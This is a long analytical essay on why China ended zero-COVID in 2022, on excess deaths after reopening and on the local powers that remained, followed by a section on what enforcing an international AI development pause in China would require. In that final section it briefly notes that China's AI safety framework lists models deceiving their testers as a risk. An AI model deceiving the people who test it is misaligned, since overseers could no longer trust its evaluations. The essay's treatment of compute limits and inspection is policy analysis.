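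Residents of Urumqi marched on 25 November, and the city promised to lift the strictest measures in low-risk areas. After posters mourning the victims disappeared at a college in Nanjing, a student stood there holding a blank sheet of paper. A man snatched it from her, but she kept standing with her arms raised. The video spread quickly, and over the weekend of 26 and 27 November people held vigils and protests in at least 39 cities, where many also held blank sheets. Some in Shanghai called for Xi and the Party to step down. In Beijing, when police told a crowd to stop demanding an end to lockdowns, the crowd sarcastically chanted for more lockdowns and more tests.

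### How large the protests were

Ong (2023), in *The CCP After the Zero-Covid Fail*, analysed the protests using a dataset of individual events. Knowt's study notes on her article, which have the same title, give the total as 183 pandemic-related protests between June and December 2022. More than 98 percent took place in urban areas, and more than 82 percent were nonviolent. Urban residents made up 53 percent of the participants and university students 35 percent. The great majority of the protests had fewer than a hundred people.

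The protesters and their targets changed over the half-year. In the summer, most protesters were residents angry at local restrictions or the people enforcing them. Students became more active from September and organized 79 percent of November's demonstrations against the regime. From 28 November until the policy ended, protesters in a second wave dropped the political slogans and focused on lockdowns. Their gatherings drew hundreds of people, more than most earlier protests.

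Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor* (2023), a database run by an American pro-democracy organization, recorded 173 protests against COVID rules between 1 June and 5 December, including 48 in September and October and 89 in November. It draws on news reports, civil society groups and Chinese social media (Freedom House 2022). Ong's dataset covers almost the same months and has almost the same total, so the two may share sources and shouldn't count as independent confirmation.

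Both are almost certainly undercounts. Thornton reports protests at more than 200 universities and colleges in late November alone, while Freedom House lists only 73 events in that movement. Wan's master's thesis, *What Were the True Demands of the “Blank Paper” Protests?* (2025), compiles 226 incidents, mainly from an X account to which people in China sent their videos. The account probably over-represents protests that were easy to film. A single student with a poster may also count as an event in one collection but not in another.

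Even at a generous 500 people per protest, the 73 protests in late November would have drawn 36,500 people, or about one in 38,000 of China's population. But most people who agreed with the protesters would not have risked joining them. Police traced participants through phone location data, stopped people in Shanghai to search their phones, and continued making arrests into the new year.

Wan also argues that most protesters wanted the government to change how it enforced zero-COVID, not to replace the government. In a national survey, Wan finds that dissatisfaction with the policy was widespread but trust in the central government held up. Respondents in China have reason to be careful with such questions, but the conclusion fits the most common slogan in Freedom House's records, "end the lockdown". It also helps explain the official response, since the leaders could satisfy this demand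 without giving up any political power.

### Ten days of changing language

On 22 November, the State Council's epidemic task force was still promising that zero-COVID would not change. On 27 November, the *People's Daily* promised in a front-page commentary to maintain the policy "unswervingly". The commentary appeared under the pen name Zhong Yin, which the paper reserves for the leadership's most authoritative messages. A second Zhong Yin commentary the next day did not mention zero-COVID.

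Pei infers that the Standing Committee held an unannounced emergency meeting on 27 November and that Xi decided there to end the policy. Besides the two commentaries, he points to a meeting of the Party's security commission on 28 November, where members discussed recent decisions by the Party centre and promised to crack down on "hostile forces". He also found a statement by the Party committee of Lin'an, a district of Hangzhou, which on 2 December studied the message of an undated Standing Committee meeting. The language differed from that of the Standing Committee's 10 November meeting.

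These clues make it very likely that the leaders made some new decision in the last days of November. They are weaker evidence for the exact date. The Lin'an committee could have been discussing a meeting on the 29th, and the security commission would have met about the protests whatever the leaders had decided about the virus.

Sun Chunlan, the vice premier who had enforced the Shanghai lockdown, gave the first public sign of the change on 30 November, when she spoke of a "new situation" and "new tasks" in fighting the epidemic. Officials now used these phrases where they had previously promised dynamic clearing.

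The National Health Commission issued its ten-point notice a week later, on 7 December. The November measures had shortened quarantine and narrowed tracing, but officials still had to find infected people and move them out of their homes. The December measures ended both practices for most people. Passengers no longer needed a negative test to use public transport, and people with mild infections could stay at home. Lei had denied in November that the government was loosening its controls, but China Daily's *Things you should know about China's latest COVID-19 measures* (2022) described the new rules as "major adjustments".

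### Four explanations

China's leaders acted soon after 26 November and gave the protesters roughly what they asked for, as would be expected if protest forced the change. In early December, Xi told Charles Michel, the president of the European Council, that people were frustrated after three years of COVID, and indicated that controls would ease. Freedom House describes the end of zero-COVID as the most consequential concession in its records.

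But the twenty measures came two weeks before the fire, so the protests cannot explain them. Police also broke up the largest political gatherings within days. Pei concludes that the protests affected when and how the policy ended, but that other pressures had already led the leaders towards relaxing it. Thornton agrees that the protests were not the primary cause.

Pei and Thornton may give the protests too little weight. Zero-COVID had always depended on most residents cooperating, and by late November people in several cities were refusing tests and tearing down barriers. Even if the government could easily disperse a crowd, it might not have been able to make ten million people take another test.

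An economic explanation fits the twenty measures better. The leaders relaxed several rules that were expensive for travellers and businesses, and on 10 November Xi asked officials to minimize the epidemic's effect on the economy. By early December, manufacturing had shrunk for four months in a row, according to a monthly survey by the business publication Caixin. In mid-December the leaders gave their annual economic conference unusual publicity.

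The timing weakens this explanation. Growth had been weakest in the second quarter, when Xi told the Party to struggle against anyone who doubted the policy. In late July, the Politburo said officials had to judge the costs in political terms.

The state had not run out of money either. Pei estimates that zero-COVID added 229 billion yuan to health spending in 2022, less than 1 percent of the 26 trillion yuan that Chinese governments spent that year. The estimate is probably too low, given what individual provinces reported spending, but even three times as much would be under 3 percent. Many cities were in serious financial trouble, but Beijing could have paid more of their bills if it had wanted to continue the policy. Economic strain gave the leaders a strong reason to end zero-COVID eventually, but it does not explain why they did so that week.

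The policy may have already failed to contain Omicron, and the government only acknowledged this by ending it. If so, cases should have kept rising even where local governments tightened their controls. The national count did reach a record after several cities had returned to lockdown. A World Health Organization official later said that the virus had been spreading "intensively" before the government lifted its restrictions.

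The reported cases are difficult to interpret. They fell during the Party Congress, and Pei offers two possible reasons. Local governments may have tightened controls to keep infections down, which would mean they could still suppress the virus in October. Or the authorities may have hidden cases, which would mean the virus had escaped control earlier than the figures show. The rise in the second half of November is also hard to interpret, because the twenty measures had loosened the tracing system, which probably contributed to it.

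By a rough estimate from Pei's averages, the controls were still preventing about 84 percent of infections, but stopping the outbreak would have taken 87 percent. Cases quadrupled in about 18 days, so they doubled about every nine days. If one infection followed another after 3.5 days, the average that Zhu and colleagues used for Omicron in Shanghai, then every ten infected people were infecting about 13 others. Without controls, they would have infected about 79.

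The estimate can be no more accurate than the official counts, and it is an average, so the virus was spreading much faster in some cities. Newer variants may also have been harder to stop than the one in Shanghai. Even so, the estimate does not suggest that the virus was completely out of control. Before Shanghai's citywide lockdown, every ten infected people infected about 18 others, and the city still cleared its outbreak.

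In November, too many places needed help at once. Shanghai had relied on thousands of people from other provinces. With large outbreaks in Guangzhou, Zhengzhou and Beijing, few provinces could have spared staff to send elsewhere.

Another possibility, and Pei's view, is that the leaders were beginning to move away from zero-COVID and intended to do so slowly, but the protests pushed them into a sudden exit. The leaders had approved the twenty measures less than three weeks after the Congress. A week before the announcement, *Health Times*, a subsidiary of the *People's Daily*, told readers that COVID symptoms were mild and short-lived for most people.

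China made almost no preparations for a wave of infections, which suggests that it had not planned the exit. The Heritage Foundation's *China’s COVID-19 About-Face Exposes the Dysfunction of Its Regime* notes that officials called zero-COVID the only way forward until days before they dropped it. State television avoided showing the maskless crowds at the football World Cup in Qatar.

It is at least as plausible that the twenty measures were meant to keep zero-COVID going with less disruption. They were the ninth revision of the national control rules, and in June the government had halved quarantine without ending the policy. If so, Lei was telling the truth when he said the government did not intend to give up.

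The most likely sequence combines parts of all four explanations. After the Congress, the leaders wanted a less disruptive version of zero-COVID, mostly for economic reasons. This version could not hold back Omicron, and frightened local officials responded with the lockdowns it was meant to prevent. By the time the protests broke out, the leaders already had to choose between letting the virus spread and repeating Shanghai's lockdown in several large cities. Without the protests, they might have hesitated for weeks or months longer, but they could have continued zero-COVID only by imposing such lockdowns.

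### Whether capacity ran out

In late March, Beijing had overridden Shanghai's leaders and locked the city down within days. It could have ordered the same in the worst-hit cities at the end of November but chose not to, so nobody found out whether it could still have enforced such lockdowns. The rough estimate above suggests that strict lockdowns might have stopped the growth in cases. The leaders therefore seem to have abandoned the policy before they reached the limit of what they could enforce.

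The case for this answer is good but not conclusive, because capacity was shrinking too. Each large outbreak used up staff and money, and residents were less willing to cooperate than in 2020. The leaders probably expected another round of lockdowns to cost more than Shanghai's and work less well, and that expectation may have been enough to end the policy even if it had not yet failed.

The end of zero-COVID shows that enforcement is a poor guide to how long any later restraint will last. In mid-November, an outside observer could have visited a sealed compound in Guangzhou, seen guards at every gate, and concluded that the policy was secure. Official promises would also have misled the observer until 27 November. The first clear public sign of a change came on 30 November, a week before the policy ended.

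### How enforcement stopped so quickly

For almost three years, many local governments had imposed more controls than the central government asked for, mainly because they feared punishment. In December, most of them stopped within days because the new instructions had removed the reason for that fear.

The twenty measures told mayors to avoid unnecessary lockdowns but still required them to bring cases to zero, so locking down too readily remained less risky for them than letting cases spread. The ten measures in practice dropped the goal of zero cases. Mayors no longer had to fear an outbreak, but if they kept the controls they would still have to pay for tests and deal with angry residents. This gave them a reason to reverse their policy even if they hadn't changed their minds about the virus.

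The party-state passed the new policy down to local officials as efficiently as it had the old one. The Lin'an committee met two days after Sun's speech, and its statement used her new phrases and left out zero-COVID. A local leader who kept the strict rules would now have been at odds with Beijing. Where local governments set their own policies, some usually keep a restriction after others have dropped it, but few Chinese officials had anything to gain by doing so.

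The legal form of the policy also made it easy to drop. Zero-COVID rested largely on Party decisions and administrative guidelines, so the leaders could end the main controls without a legislative vote or a court ruling. They did not have to admit a mistake either. According to Pei, no official media outlet explicitly declared the end of zero-COVID; the phrase disappeared from announcements.

Much of the workforce was temporary. According to Knowt's summary of Ong, local authorities had hired outsiders when the residents' committees could no longer cope, and these workers had weaker ties to the people they controlled than volunteers did. In December the authorities dismissed them and took down the testing booths. Thornton reports that some workers went home without their full wages.

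Once the testing stopped, many infections went unreported, so officials could not trace those patients' contacts or seal their buildings. Any city that tried to keep its controls would have received new cases from its neighbours every day, as Jiangsu and Zhejiang had from Shanghai that spring. Within a few weeks, the virus was so widespread that even the central government could no longer have restored zero-COVID.

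## December 2022 to 2026: the deaths after reopening and the powers that remained

In mid-November 2022, COVID cases in China were doubling about every nine days. *Sex- and age-specific differences in excess mortality in China* (Li, 2025) cites an estimate that infections doubled every 1.6 days in the second half of December. *Excess mortality in Mainland China after the end of the Zero COVID* (Fung, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports that, judging by official surveillance data, about nine in ten people caught the virus between 16 December and 19 January. That is more than 1.2 billion people. The wave had subsided by February.

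Officials reported about 81,000 COVID deaths in hospitals between 9 December and 30 January. This figure excludes deaths at home and in nursing homes, and Huang, Li and Yin (2023) note in *Inferring China's excess mortality during the COVID-19 pandemic* that only about a quarter of deaths in China happen in hospitals. If COVID deaths followed the same pattern, the hospital count implies more than 300,000 deaths in total. During the wave, Michael Ryan, the World Health Organization's head of emergencies, criticized China's definition of a COVID death as extremely narrow because it covered only respiratory failure caused directly by the virus.

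### Estimating deaths without death records

Researchers get around such definitions by estimating excess deaths, the number of deaths from all causes above what they would have expected without the epidemic. The total includes people who died of something else because the hospitals were full. When a country publishes its death registrations, researchers can subtract the expected deaths from the registered ones. They had no national registration data for China's wave, so they had to estimate both numbers.

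Fung and colleagues searched Chinese and English databases up to August 2025 and found seven peer-reviewed studies of excess deaths in the wave. Two used death records from parts of Shanghai. One covered the city of Taiyuan for the whole of 2022, so it is of little use for measuring a wave that began in December. The other four made national estimates.

| Study | Evidence | Coverage | Excess deaths |
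|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Internet searches | Everyone, December to February | 0.71 million |
| Raphson and Lipsitch | Academic obituaries | Urban residents, December and January | 0.92 million |
| Jha and colleagues | Survey about deaths in the family | Everyone, December and January | 1.35 million |
| *Excess All-Cause Mortality in China After Ending the Zero COVID Policy* | University obituaries and internet searches | People aged 30 and over, December and January | 1.87 million |

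Huang and colleagues estimated excess deaths from searches on Baidu, China's main search engine. They took six terms that people look up after a death, including "obituary" and "cremation", and compared each day's searches with the average for the same month in 2018 and 2019. They assumed that deaths had changed by the same percentage. If searches in a province with 1,000 deaths on a normal day ran 20 percent above average, they counted 200 excess deaths. Searches had been a reliable guide to deaths before the pandemic. A formula based on data from 2011 to 2017 predicted the provinces' deaths in 2018 and 2019 without significant error.

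The highest estimate, 1.87 million deaths nationwide, was based on obituaries from three universities. Peking University, Tsinghua University and the Harbin Institute of Technology publish a notice for every current or retired employee who dies. They had about 47,000 such employees, of whom 203 died in December and January. At the two Beijing universities, deaths in December were five times the expected number. The researchers compared the rise in deaths with the rise in searches for funeral terms in the same regions, and used the ratio to estimate deaths in the rest of China from searches there. The national estimate therefore depends on a sample of 203 deaths, and its error range is 0.71 to 4.43 million.

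Both methods could be biased. Reports of crowded crematoriums may have prompted people to search for "cremation" when nobody in their family had died, which would make the estimates too high. University staff are older than the general population but get better medical care, so estimates based on their deaths could be too high or too low. Those estimates also depend on which institution is chosen. Fung and colleagues cite a later paper which found that before the pandemic, members of the Chinese Academy of Engineering had died at twice the rate of members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences.

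### How the baseline changes the result

Fung and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the expected number of deaths, since a lower expected number leaves a larger excess. Huang and colleagues expected 2.2 million deaths over 90 days. The university obituary study used an expected 1.3 million over 62 days, excluding people under 30. Per day, however, the two figures are much closer, at about 24,400 and 21,000.

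The baseline years each study used probably matter more. Huang and colleagues compared the wave with 2018 and 2019, before the pandemic, while the obituary study compared it with the zero-COVID years. Huang and colleagues estimated that deaths in the winters of 2020–21 and 2021–22 were about 230,000 below the pre-pandemic level. If they had used those two winters as their baseline, with the same data and method, their estimate for the wave would have been 0.94 million instead of 0.71 million.

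Li shows the effect in an extreme form, using the sample surveys in China's official population yearbook. Deaths between November 2022 and October 2023 were 9 percent below the number expected from 2015–2019 death rates, but 1.98 million above the number expected from 2021 rates. The second figure is close to the highest national estimate but is weak evidence for it, because deaths in Li's data were 30 percent lower in 2021 than the earlier rates would predict, and a fall of that size in one year isn't believable. The surveys cover only about one person in a thousand in most years and probably missed many deaths.

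### What the Shanghai records add

Fung and colleagues scored each study's risk of bias on a ten-point scale, where six or more means low risk. The two Shanghai studies scored ten, and the other five scored below six.

In one Shanghai town of 66,703 people, officials registered 317 deaths in December and January, 153.6 percent more than the expected 125. In a district of the city, they registered 20,990 deaths between 7 December and 23 February, 174.3 percent more than the expected 7,651. The district's excess of about 13,300 deaths equals a sixth of the official count of COVID deaths in hospitals for the whole country.

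These records fit surprisingly well with the obituary study's estimate that deaths across Shanghai were 176 percent above expectation. They are harder to reconcile with Huang and colleagues, whose figures for December and January imply a national rise of about 45 percent. Deaths may have risen more in Shanghai than elsewhere because its population is unusually old. But if nine in ten people across the country caught the virus, it is hard to see why the national rise would have been less than a third of Shanghai's.

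If deaths nationally rose by half the percentage they did in Shanghai, from a normal rate of 24,400 a day, there would have been about 1.2 or 1.3 million excess deaths in two months. Jha and colleagues' survey, which relies on neither obituaries nor searches, gives an estimate of 1.35 million. A total between one and two million therefore looks most likely, in which case the official count included fewer than one in ten of these deaths.

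Several epidemiological models also estimate that the virus itself killed between 1.18 and 1.44 million people, close to the 1.55 million that Cai and colleagues had forecast in May 2022. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because such models take their death rates from places like Hong Kong. Another team that did so estimated only 153,000 to 249,000 deaths.

### Lives saved or deaths delayed

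Using the same method, Huang and colleagues estimate that China had 1.48 million fewer deaths than normal during the zero-COVID years, from January 2020 to November 2022. After subtracting the 0.71 million excess deaths of the following winter, they conclude that China may have saved about 768,000 lives.

The result depends heavily on which estimate of the winter's deaths one subtracts. Jha and colleagues' figure reduces the saving to about 130,000 lives, while the obituary study's turns it into a loss of about 390,000. These totals are rough because the studies use different baselines, but they show that it is uncertain whether the total is a saving or a loss.

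The 1.48 million figure is also doubtful. The largest monthly fall in the series, about 138,000 deaths, was in January 2020, although the Wuhan lockdown began only on the 23rd. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that quarantine rules may have changed how people mourned. A family that could not hold a proper funeral had less reason to search for wreaths, and the study's method would have counted the missing searches as lives saved.

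Other research suggests a much smaller effect. Li cites a global study that estimated about 17,900 excess deaths in China in 2020 and 2021, whereas Huang and colleagues' figures for those years add up to 1.39 million fewer deaths than normal. Death registries suggest that some of the fall was real. In the first three months of 2020, deaths did not increase outside Wuhan, and fewer people died of certain other diseases, perhaps because people stayed at home and caught fewer infections. Zero-COVID probably reduced deaths from other causes, but by far less than 1.48 million.

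Even a perfect count of this kind would compare China with a world that had no pandemic. In 2020 China's leaders could only suppress the virus or let it spread among people who had no vaccine. Li puts the global average for 2020 and 2021 at 120 excess deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate China would have had at least 1.7 million excess deaths in those two years, and probably more, since its population is older than the world average.

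The policy prevented some deaths and postponed many others. By the time the virus did spread, most people in China had been vaccinated, and roughly one infection in a thousand was fatal. Many of the people who died that winter had lived up to three years longer than they might have without the policy. At Peking University, 80 percent of the dead were 85 or older, an age at which three years is much of the life remaining.

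China could have prevented many more deaths by preparing for reopening with the vaccinations and antiviral drugs that Cai and colleagues had tested in their model. Some of the elderly had been vaccinated since that study, so there was less left to gain. But if better preparation had prevented even half of the deaths, another 500,000 to one million people would have survived the winter, about as many as Huang and colleagues estimate the entire policy saved.

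Their monthly figures may also help explain why the policy ended. They estimate about 191,000 excess deaths in October and November 2022, before the government dropped its controls. Huang and colleagues suggest that infections were already widespread. If so, the government had lost control of the virus during the Party Congress, and by ending the policy in December the leaders were only acknowledging that.

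This is hard to believe, because at one death per thousand infections, 191,000 deaths would require nearly 200 million infections. The authorities were reporting about 10,000 infections a day in early November, and with so much testing they could hardly have missed or hidden nearly 200 million. The searches may instead reflect people's attention to deaths under lockdown that autumn.

### The powers that remained

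The testing booths and health code checks were gone, but the lowest levels of city government kept much of the authority they had gained under zero-COVID.

In *Pandemic State-Building*, An and Zhang trace this change through national laws and the regulations of Beijing, Shanghai and Shenzhen. They argue that from 2012 onwards the leadership considered giving more power to the subdistricts and the neighbourhood communities below them, but hesitated because local officials with more power over residents are also harder for the central government to control. As late as 2019, central rules stressed the separation between government offices and the residents' committees. During the pandemic the leadership gave the subdistricts and communities more power, because the government could not run quarantines and lockdowns without them.

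In January 2021 the national legislature revised the law on administrative penalties and expressly allowed subdistricts to impose them for the first time. Shanghai then transferred 479 of its urban management authorities' 680 enforcement tasks to subdistricts, while Shenzhen transferred 475 and Beijing 452. Many of the tasks were mundane, such as penalizing people for smoking in public places. Shenzhen went further and let subdistricts suspend some businesses, including internet services and after-school care.

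The neighbourhood communities gained staff, money and a standing duty to collect information about residents and report it to higher levels of government. Shanghai set up urban management workstations in 6,002 of its 6,132 communities. Beijing began to recruit the best neighbourhood workers into the civil service, which gave them the same reason as other officials to please their superiors. An and Zhang write that Beijing now in effect treats the communities as a sixth level of government.

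An and Zhang think the leadership meant these changes to last. The central documents gave communities emergency powers in general terms and did not cite the pandemic as the reason. In late 2023, a year after the controls ended, An and Zhang saw no sign that the government was taking the powers back. Cities were running campaigns to extend law enforcement over the "final one kilometer" to residents, and many provinces were appointing police officers to the Party committees of subdistricts and communities. The police had also used neighbourhood monitoring to find people who joined the November 2022 protests.

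Officials present all this as an improvement in public services. An and Zhang accept that this is partly true, because the same plans promise more childcare and more visits to elderly residents. But they point out that such services were already expanding before 2020, and that the sharp change came in enforcement and monitoring. The government now collects much more information about its residents than before the pandemic, but Fung and colleagues, writing in 2026, still had no national death records for the winter of 2022–23.

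An and Zhang estimate that the party-state could now restore pandemic-level control almost immediately in a single locality and within a few weeks across large regions. Building the system the first time took most of two years.

That probably overestimates what the state can do. Their evidence consists mostly of laws and plans from three of China's richest cities, and they acknowledge that local governments have carried out the program unevenly. The power to fine smokers is also of little use in locking down a city. The 2022 lockdowns also depended on temporary workers, property companies, medical teams from other provinces and cooperative residents, and the new laws secured none of these.

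The legal powers may also matter less than An and Zhang suggest, because the party-state locked down Wuhan in January 2020 without them. Since then it has gained more staff in each neighbourhood, better records of who lives there, and officials who have done the work before. These would make a second campaign easier to start but would do less to keep it going, because by 2022, in An and Zhang's view, zero-COVID had strained public finances and people's patience to about the limit.

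The new system is also expensive to maintain. China has almost 9,000 subdistricts and about 117,000 neighbourhood organizations, and the neighbourhood organizations alone have some 4.3 million staff. Beijing has to fund these officials' work and, because it doesn't fully trust them, the Party inspectors who supervise them. An and Zhang warn that local governments came out of zero-COVID with their weakest finances in decades, and that funding the neighbourhoods could take money from other priorities, including technological innovation.

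## From 2025: what enforcing an AI development pause in China would require

The neighbourhood staff and powers that China kept after zero-COVID would do little to help enforce an AI development pause. A few companies build frontier models, using thousands of expensive chips, so officials would have to inspect data centres and laboratories rather than flats. How hard that would be depends on what the pause forbids.

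*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) includes a full draft of such a treaty. Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit whose researchers think that AI far more capable than humans would probably wipe out humanity if built with today's methods. The United States and China would lead the agreement, which might last for decades. Neither government is close to signing anything like it. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (Lee, 2026) reports that neither side agreed to slow down at the two countries' September 2026 summit. But the draft is specific enough to show what China would have to enforce.

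### What the draft agreement forbids

The draft bans any training run that uses more than 10²⁴ (a trillion trillion) operations. Some developers had already passed this limit by 2025, including the Chinese company DeepSeek, which used about four times the limit to train its R1 model. Companies could keep running such models but could not use more than 10²³ operations to train them further.

Runs of 10²² to 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, who would check that the code used only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no approval.

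To enforce these limits, governments would have to know where the chips are. The draft measures computing power in units of the H100, a common AI chip made by Nvidia. Anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep it in a declared facility. Each country would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. It would then have to update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving AI chips. A broken chip would count as a working one until the treaty's technical body had certified its destruction.

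Scher and colleagues chose 16 chips because a cluster of that size needs about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years to perform 10²⁴. A small company could therefore own such a cluster without being able to do much forbidden training.

Inspectors would monitor how owners used their chips at the declared sites. They could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the declared work to see whether the results matched. They could also slow the connections between groups of chips, because training a model requires much more communication between chips than running it. If they still couldn't tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

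Limits on computing power alone would not stop progress, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer operations. The draft therefore also restricts research into better general training methods, training spread across many sites, and more efficient AI chips. Work on specific applications such as medical diagnosis would remain legal. Each country would need an agency to explain the rules to researchers and penalize violations. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers, track where they worked, and place auditors in high-risk organizations.

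### The two enforcement tasks

Scher and colleagues take most of their precedents from arms control, such as nuclear site inspections. The table's comparison with zero-COVID is an inference from their provisions and from China's record between 2020 and 2022.

| | Zero-COVID | The draft agreement in China |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | 1.4 billion people | About nine leading developers, owners of large chip clusters, chip makers, and probably a few thousand researchers |
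| How officials detect a breach | Mass testing, fever clinics, contact tracing | Chip registers, inspectors on site, power use, intelligence, informants |
| Who enforces | About 4 million community workers, plus police and medical staff | A national agency, police, and American and Chinese inspectors |
| What local officials gain or lose | They could lose their posts over an outbreak | They could lose investment and prestige by restricting a local company |
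| How soon a missed breach shows | Within days or weeks, as new cases | Possibly not until someone uses the model |

### Far fewer people to watch

The draft would directly affect only a small part of China's population, whereas zero-COVID required something of everyone. The research firm SemiAnalysis recently reviewed nine leading Chinese AI developers, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Scher and colleagues counted the contributors to papers on three Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3, Alibaba's Qwen3 and Moonshot's Kimi K2, and their counts add up to 544. If the teams at all nine companies were about as large as these three on average, the companies would employ roughly 1,600 contributors. China had about 2,500 community workers in 2020 for each of those contributors.

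The total could be several times higher and still be manageable. Chip manufacturing involves many more people, but inspectors could watch the factories instead of each employee.

Large data centres are also easier to find than infected people. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, an August 2025 talk on an earlier version of the draft, Scher (2025) pointed out that one H100 uses about as much electricity as an average home, so a centre with 50,000 of them uses as much as a town. Companies also often announce where they are building such centres. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably find centres with as few as 10,000 chips.

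New chips should be relatively easy to track because so few factories make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC produces around 90 percent of the most advanced of these chips. Foreign inspectors would have more trouble monitoring China's own emerging chip industry, but a Chinese government that wanted to enforce the pause could easily send officials to the factories.

Violations also don't spread the way infections do. Zero-COVID struggled in late 2022 partly because several large cities needed help at once. An illegal training run in Shanghai would not by itself cause another in Nanjing, so one team of experts could inspect the two cities in turn.

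Unlike zero-COVID, a pause would not require most residents to cooperate. Nobody would have to queue for a test, and the government would not have to deliver groceries to millions of people. Enforcement would therefore put little strain on the public's patience and cost local governments little, although affected companies and their investors would lose a great deal.

### No equivalent of a daily test

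A COVID swab gave officials a fairly clear result within a day or so, and that result meant the same thing in every city. Inspectors have no comparable test for AI training. Scher acknowledged that methods for telling from the outside what a set of chips is doing are at an early stage of research. Until they improve, the draft relies on keeping inspectors at the declared sites or having the chips switched off.

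This doesn't help with chips that nobody has declared. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear whether governments could find a centre with 1,000 chips, and they expect the search to become quite difficult below 100. By their figures, a hidden cluster of 1,000 H100s would cost about $31 million and could reach the draft's limit in about 12 days if it ran as efficiently as a small one. It would use about as much electricity as 1,000 homes.

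Models trained with more than 10²⁴ operations already exist, so this is less serious than it sounds. The same cluster would need about 15 months to use ten times as many operations as DeepSeek-R1, which would give inspectors much longer to find it. The draft's low limit therefore leaves a margin for small violations. That margin would shrink as training methods improved, so the limit on computing power depends on the ban on research.

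The research ban is the hardest part of the plan to check, and Scher called it one of the weak points. A few people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without using enough electricity to be noticed. Scher and colleagues expect determined intelligence services to notice large secret projects but are much less confident that they would notice small ones.

Zero-COVID also had the advantage that its failures soon became visible as new cases, whereas a secret training run might go unnoticed unless someone talked, released the model or used it to do something conspicuous.

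Leaders in Beijing would find it hard to know whether the pause was working. During zero-COVID, they received case numbers every day, and although some were false, a large outbreak was hard to hide for long. If inspectors enforcing a pause found no illegal training for a year, leaders would not know whether everyone had complied or the inspectors had missed something.

Officials enforcing an AI pause could also tolerate fewer serious failures than those enforcing zero-COVID. Shanghai missed some infections in 2022 and still ended its outbreak. Scher and colleagues argue that no one, anywhere, can be allowed to build superintelligence even once. Most violations would fall far short of that, but a government might not know which ones mattered until it was too late.

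Without a routine test, informants matter much more. The draft would protect employees who reported violations and offer them asylum abroad. Colville notes in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that many Chinese laboratories have no whistleblower policy. Chinese rules from 2025 require companies to report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but not to the public, and the same is true in the United States.

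Reports to the authorities may be enough when Beijing wants to control its own companies. But an engineer who suspected the government itself was behind a secret project would take a much greater risk by reporting it. Wuhan's police punished people just for sharing warnings about the virus, and an engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret laboratory would probably expect worse punishment.

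### How China enforces its AI rules now

China already regulates AI, but its rules barely address how much computing power companies use for training. According to Chambers, a publisher of legal guides, AI companies face requirements on licensing, registration, data protection and content controls. SemiAnalysis found that the binding rules mainly cover applications and their effects on users. The government's latest AI safety framework lists risks such as models deceiving the people who test them but, according to SemiAnalysis, imposes no duties based on what a model can do.

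The nine companies in the SemiAnalysis review released 857 models between 2021 and mid-September 2026, but SemiAnalysis could match a published safety result to only 31 of them. The companies may have tested more in private, so the figure is better evidence of what outsiders can check than of how careful the companies are.

The government's own tests are not designed for a pause either. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cites sample safety-test questions that check a model's political content. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a think tank tied to the government, also runs safety assessments, but ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that it invites companies to register for them. In 2025, China launched a network of institutions as its counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI's *AI Safety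 in China #19* said at the time that the network's domestic mandate and ability to test models were unclear.

To enforce a pause, China would have to create an agency with the skill to judge a training run and the authority to stop it. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* (June 2026) found that neither China nor the United States had an institutional structure that combined technical evaluation of models with authority over national security and industrial policy.

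The party-state can build enforcement systems quickly. In 2020 it had health codes running in much of the country within about two months. But shop assistants could check health codes with very little instruction, while inspecting AI training code takes years of experience. Many people with that experience probably work for the companies they would have to inspect.

### Regulators and local governments

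*Local Detours on a Narrow Path*, a 2025 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, considers how a pause could fail in China's political system. It examines *A Narrow Path*, a proposal by the campaign group ControlAI that begins with a 20-year moratorium on the most powerful models. The proposal would let national regulators with "adequate independence from political decision-making" stop training runs, revoke licences and dissolve companies.

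The post argues that Chinese regulators don't have this independence. In 2020, China's securities regulator blocked the stock market listing of the financial company Ant Group at the last minute. According to the post, the central authorities had pushed for this after Ant's founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticized financial regulation.

The Ant case shows that a regulator will give way to the leadership, but also how quickly the leadership can stop a very large company from doing what it wants. If China's leaders wanted a pause, an obedient regulator would make it easier to enforce. But no regulator could hold them to the rules if they lost interest or decided to cheat. The lack of an independent regulator is therefore a stronger reason to doubt that a pause would last than to doubt that China could impose one.

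The post recommends demanding that regulators be competent and open rather than independent. It considers China's civil nuclear industry a success because the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects it alongside Chinese bodies within Party-led ministries. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft is closer to this model than ControlAI's proposal, because the draft puts foreign inspectors at the sites.

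Local governments are a more serious problem. Their leaders want growth, investment and prestige, and a successful AI company brings all three. The post mentions iFlytek in Anhui province and the cloud computing centres in Guizhou as businesses local officials might want to protect. During a national campaign for cleaner air between 2013 and 2017, local governments in Hebei and Shandong protected polluting industries by under-reporting emissions, switching off monitoring equipment and delaying enforcement. They changed only when Beijing sent inspection teams that bypassed them.

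This is probably a better guide than zero-COVID to how local officials would behave in a pause. No mayor wanted the virus, but under a pause a mayor would have to act against a company that brought the city jobs, taxes and a good reputation. If an inspector then found nothing, the mayor would have upset an important employer for no benefit.

Local protection of companies is a smaller danger than it was with pollution, because Beijing would have to watch only a handful of frontier developers instead of thousands of factories. It would matter more for smaller data centres, which Beijing would have trouble finding without local help.

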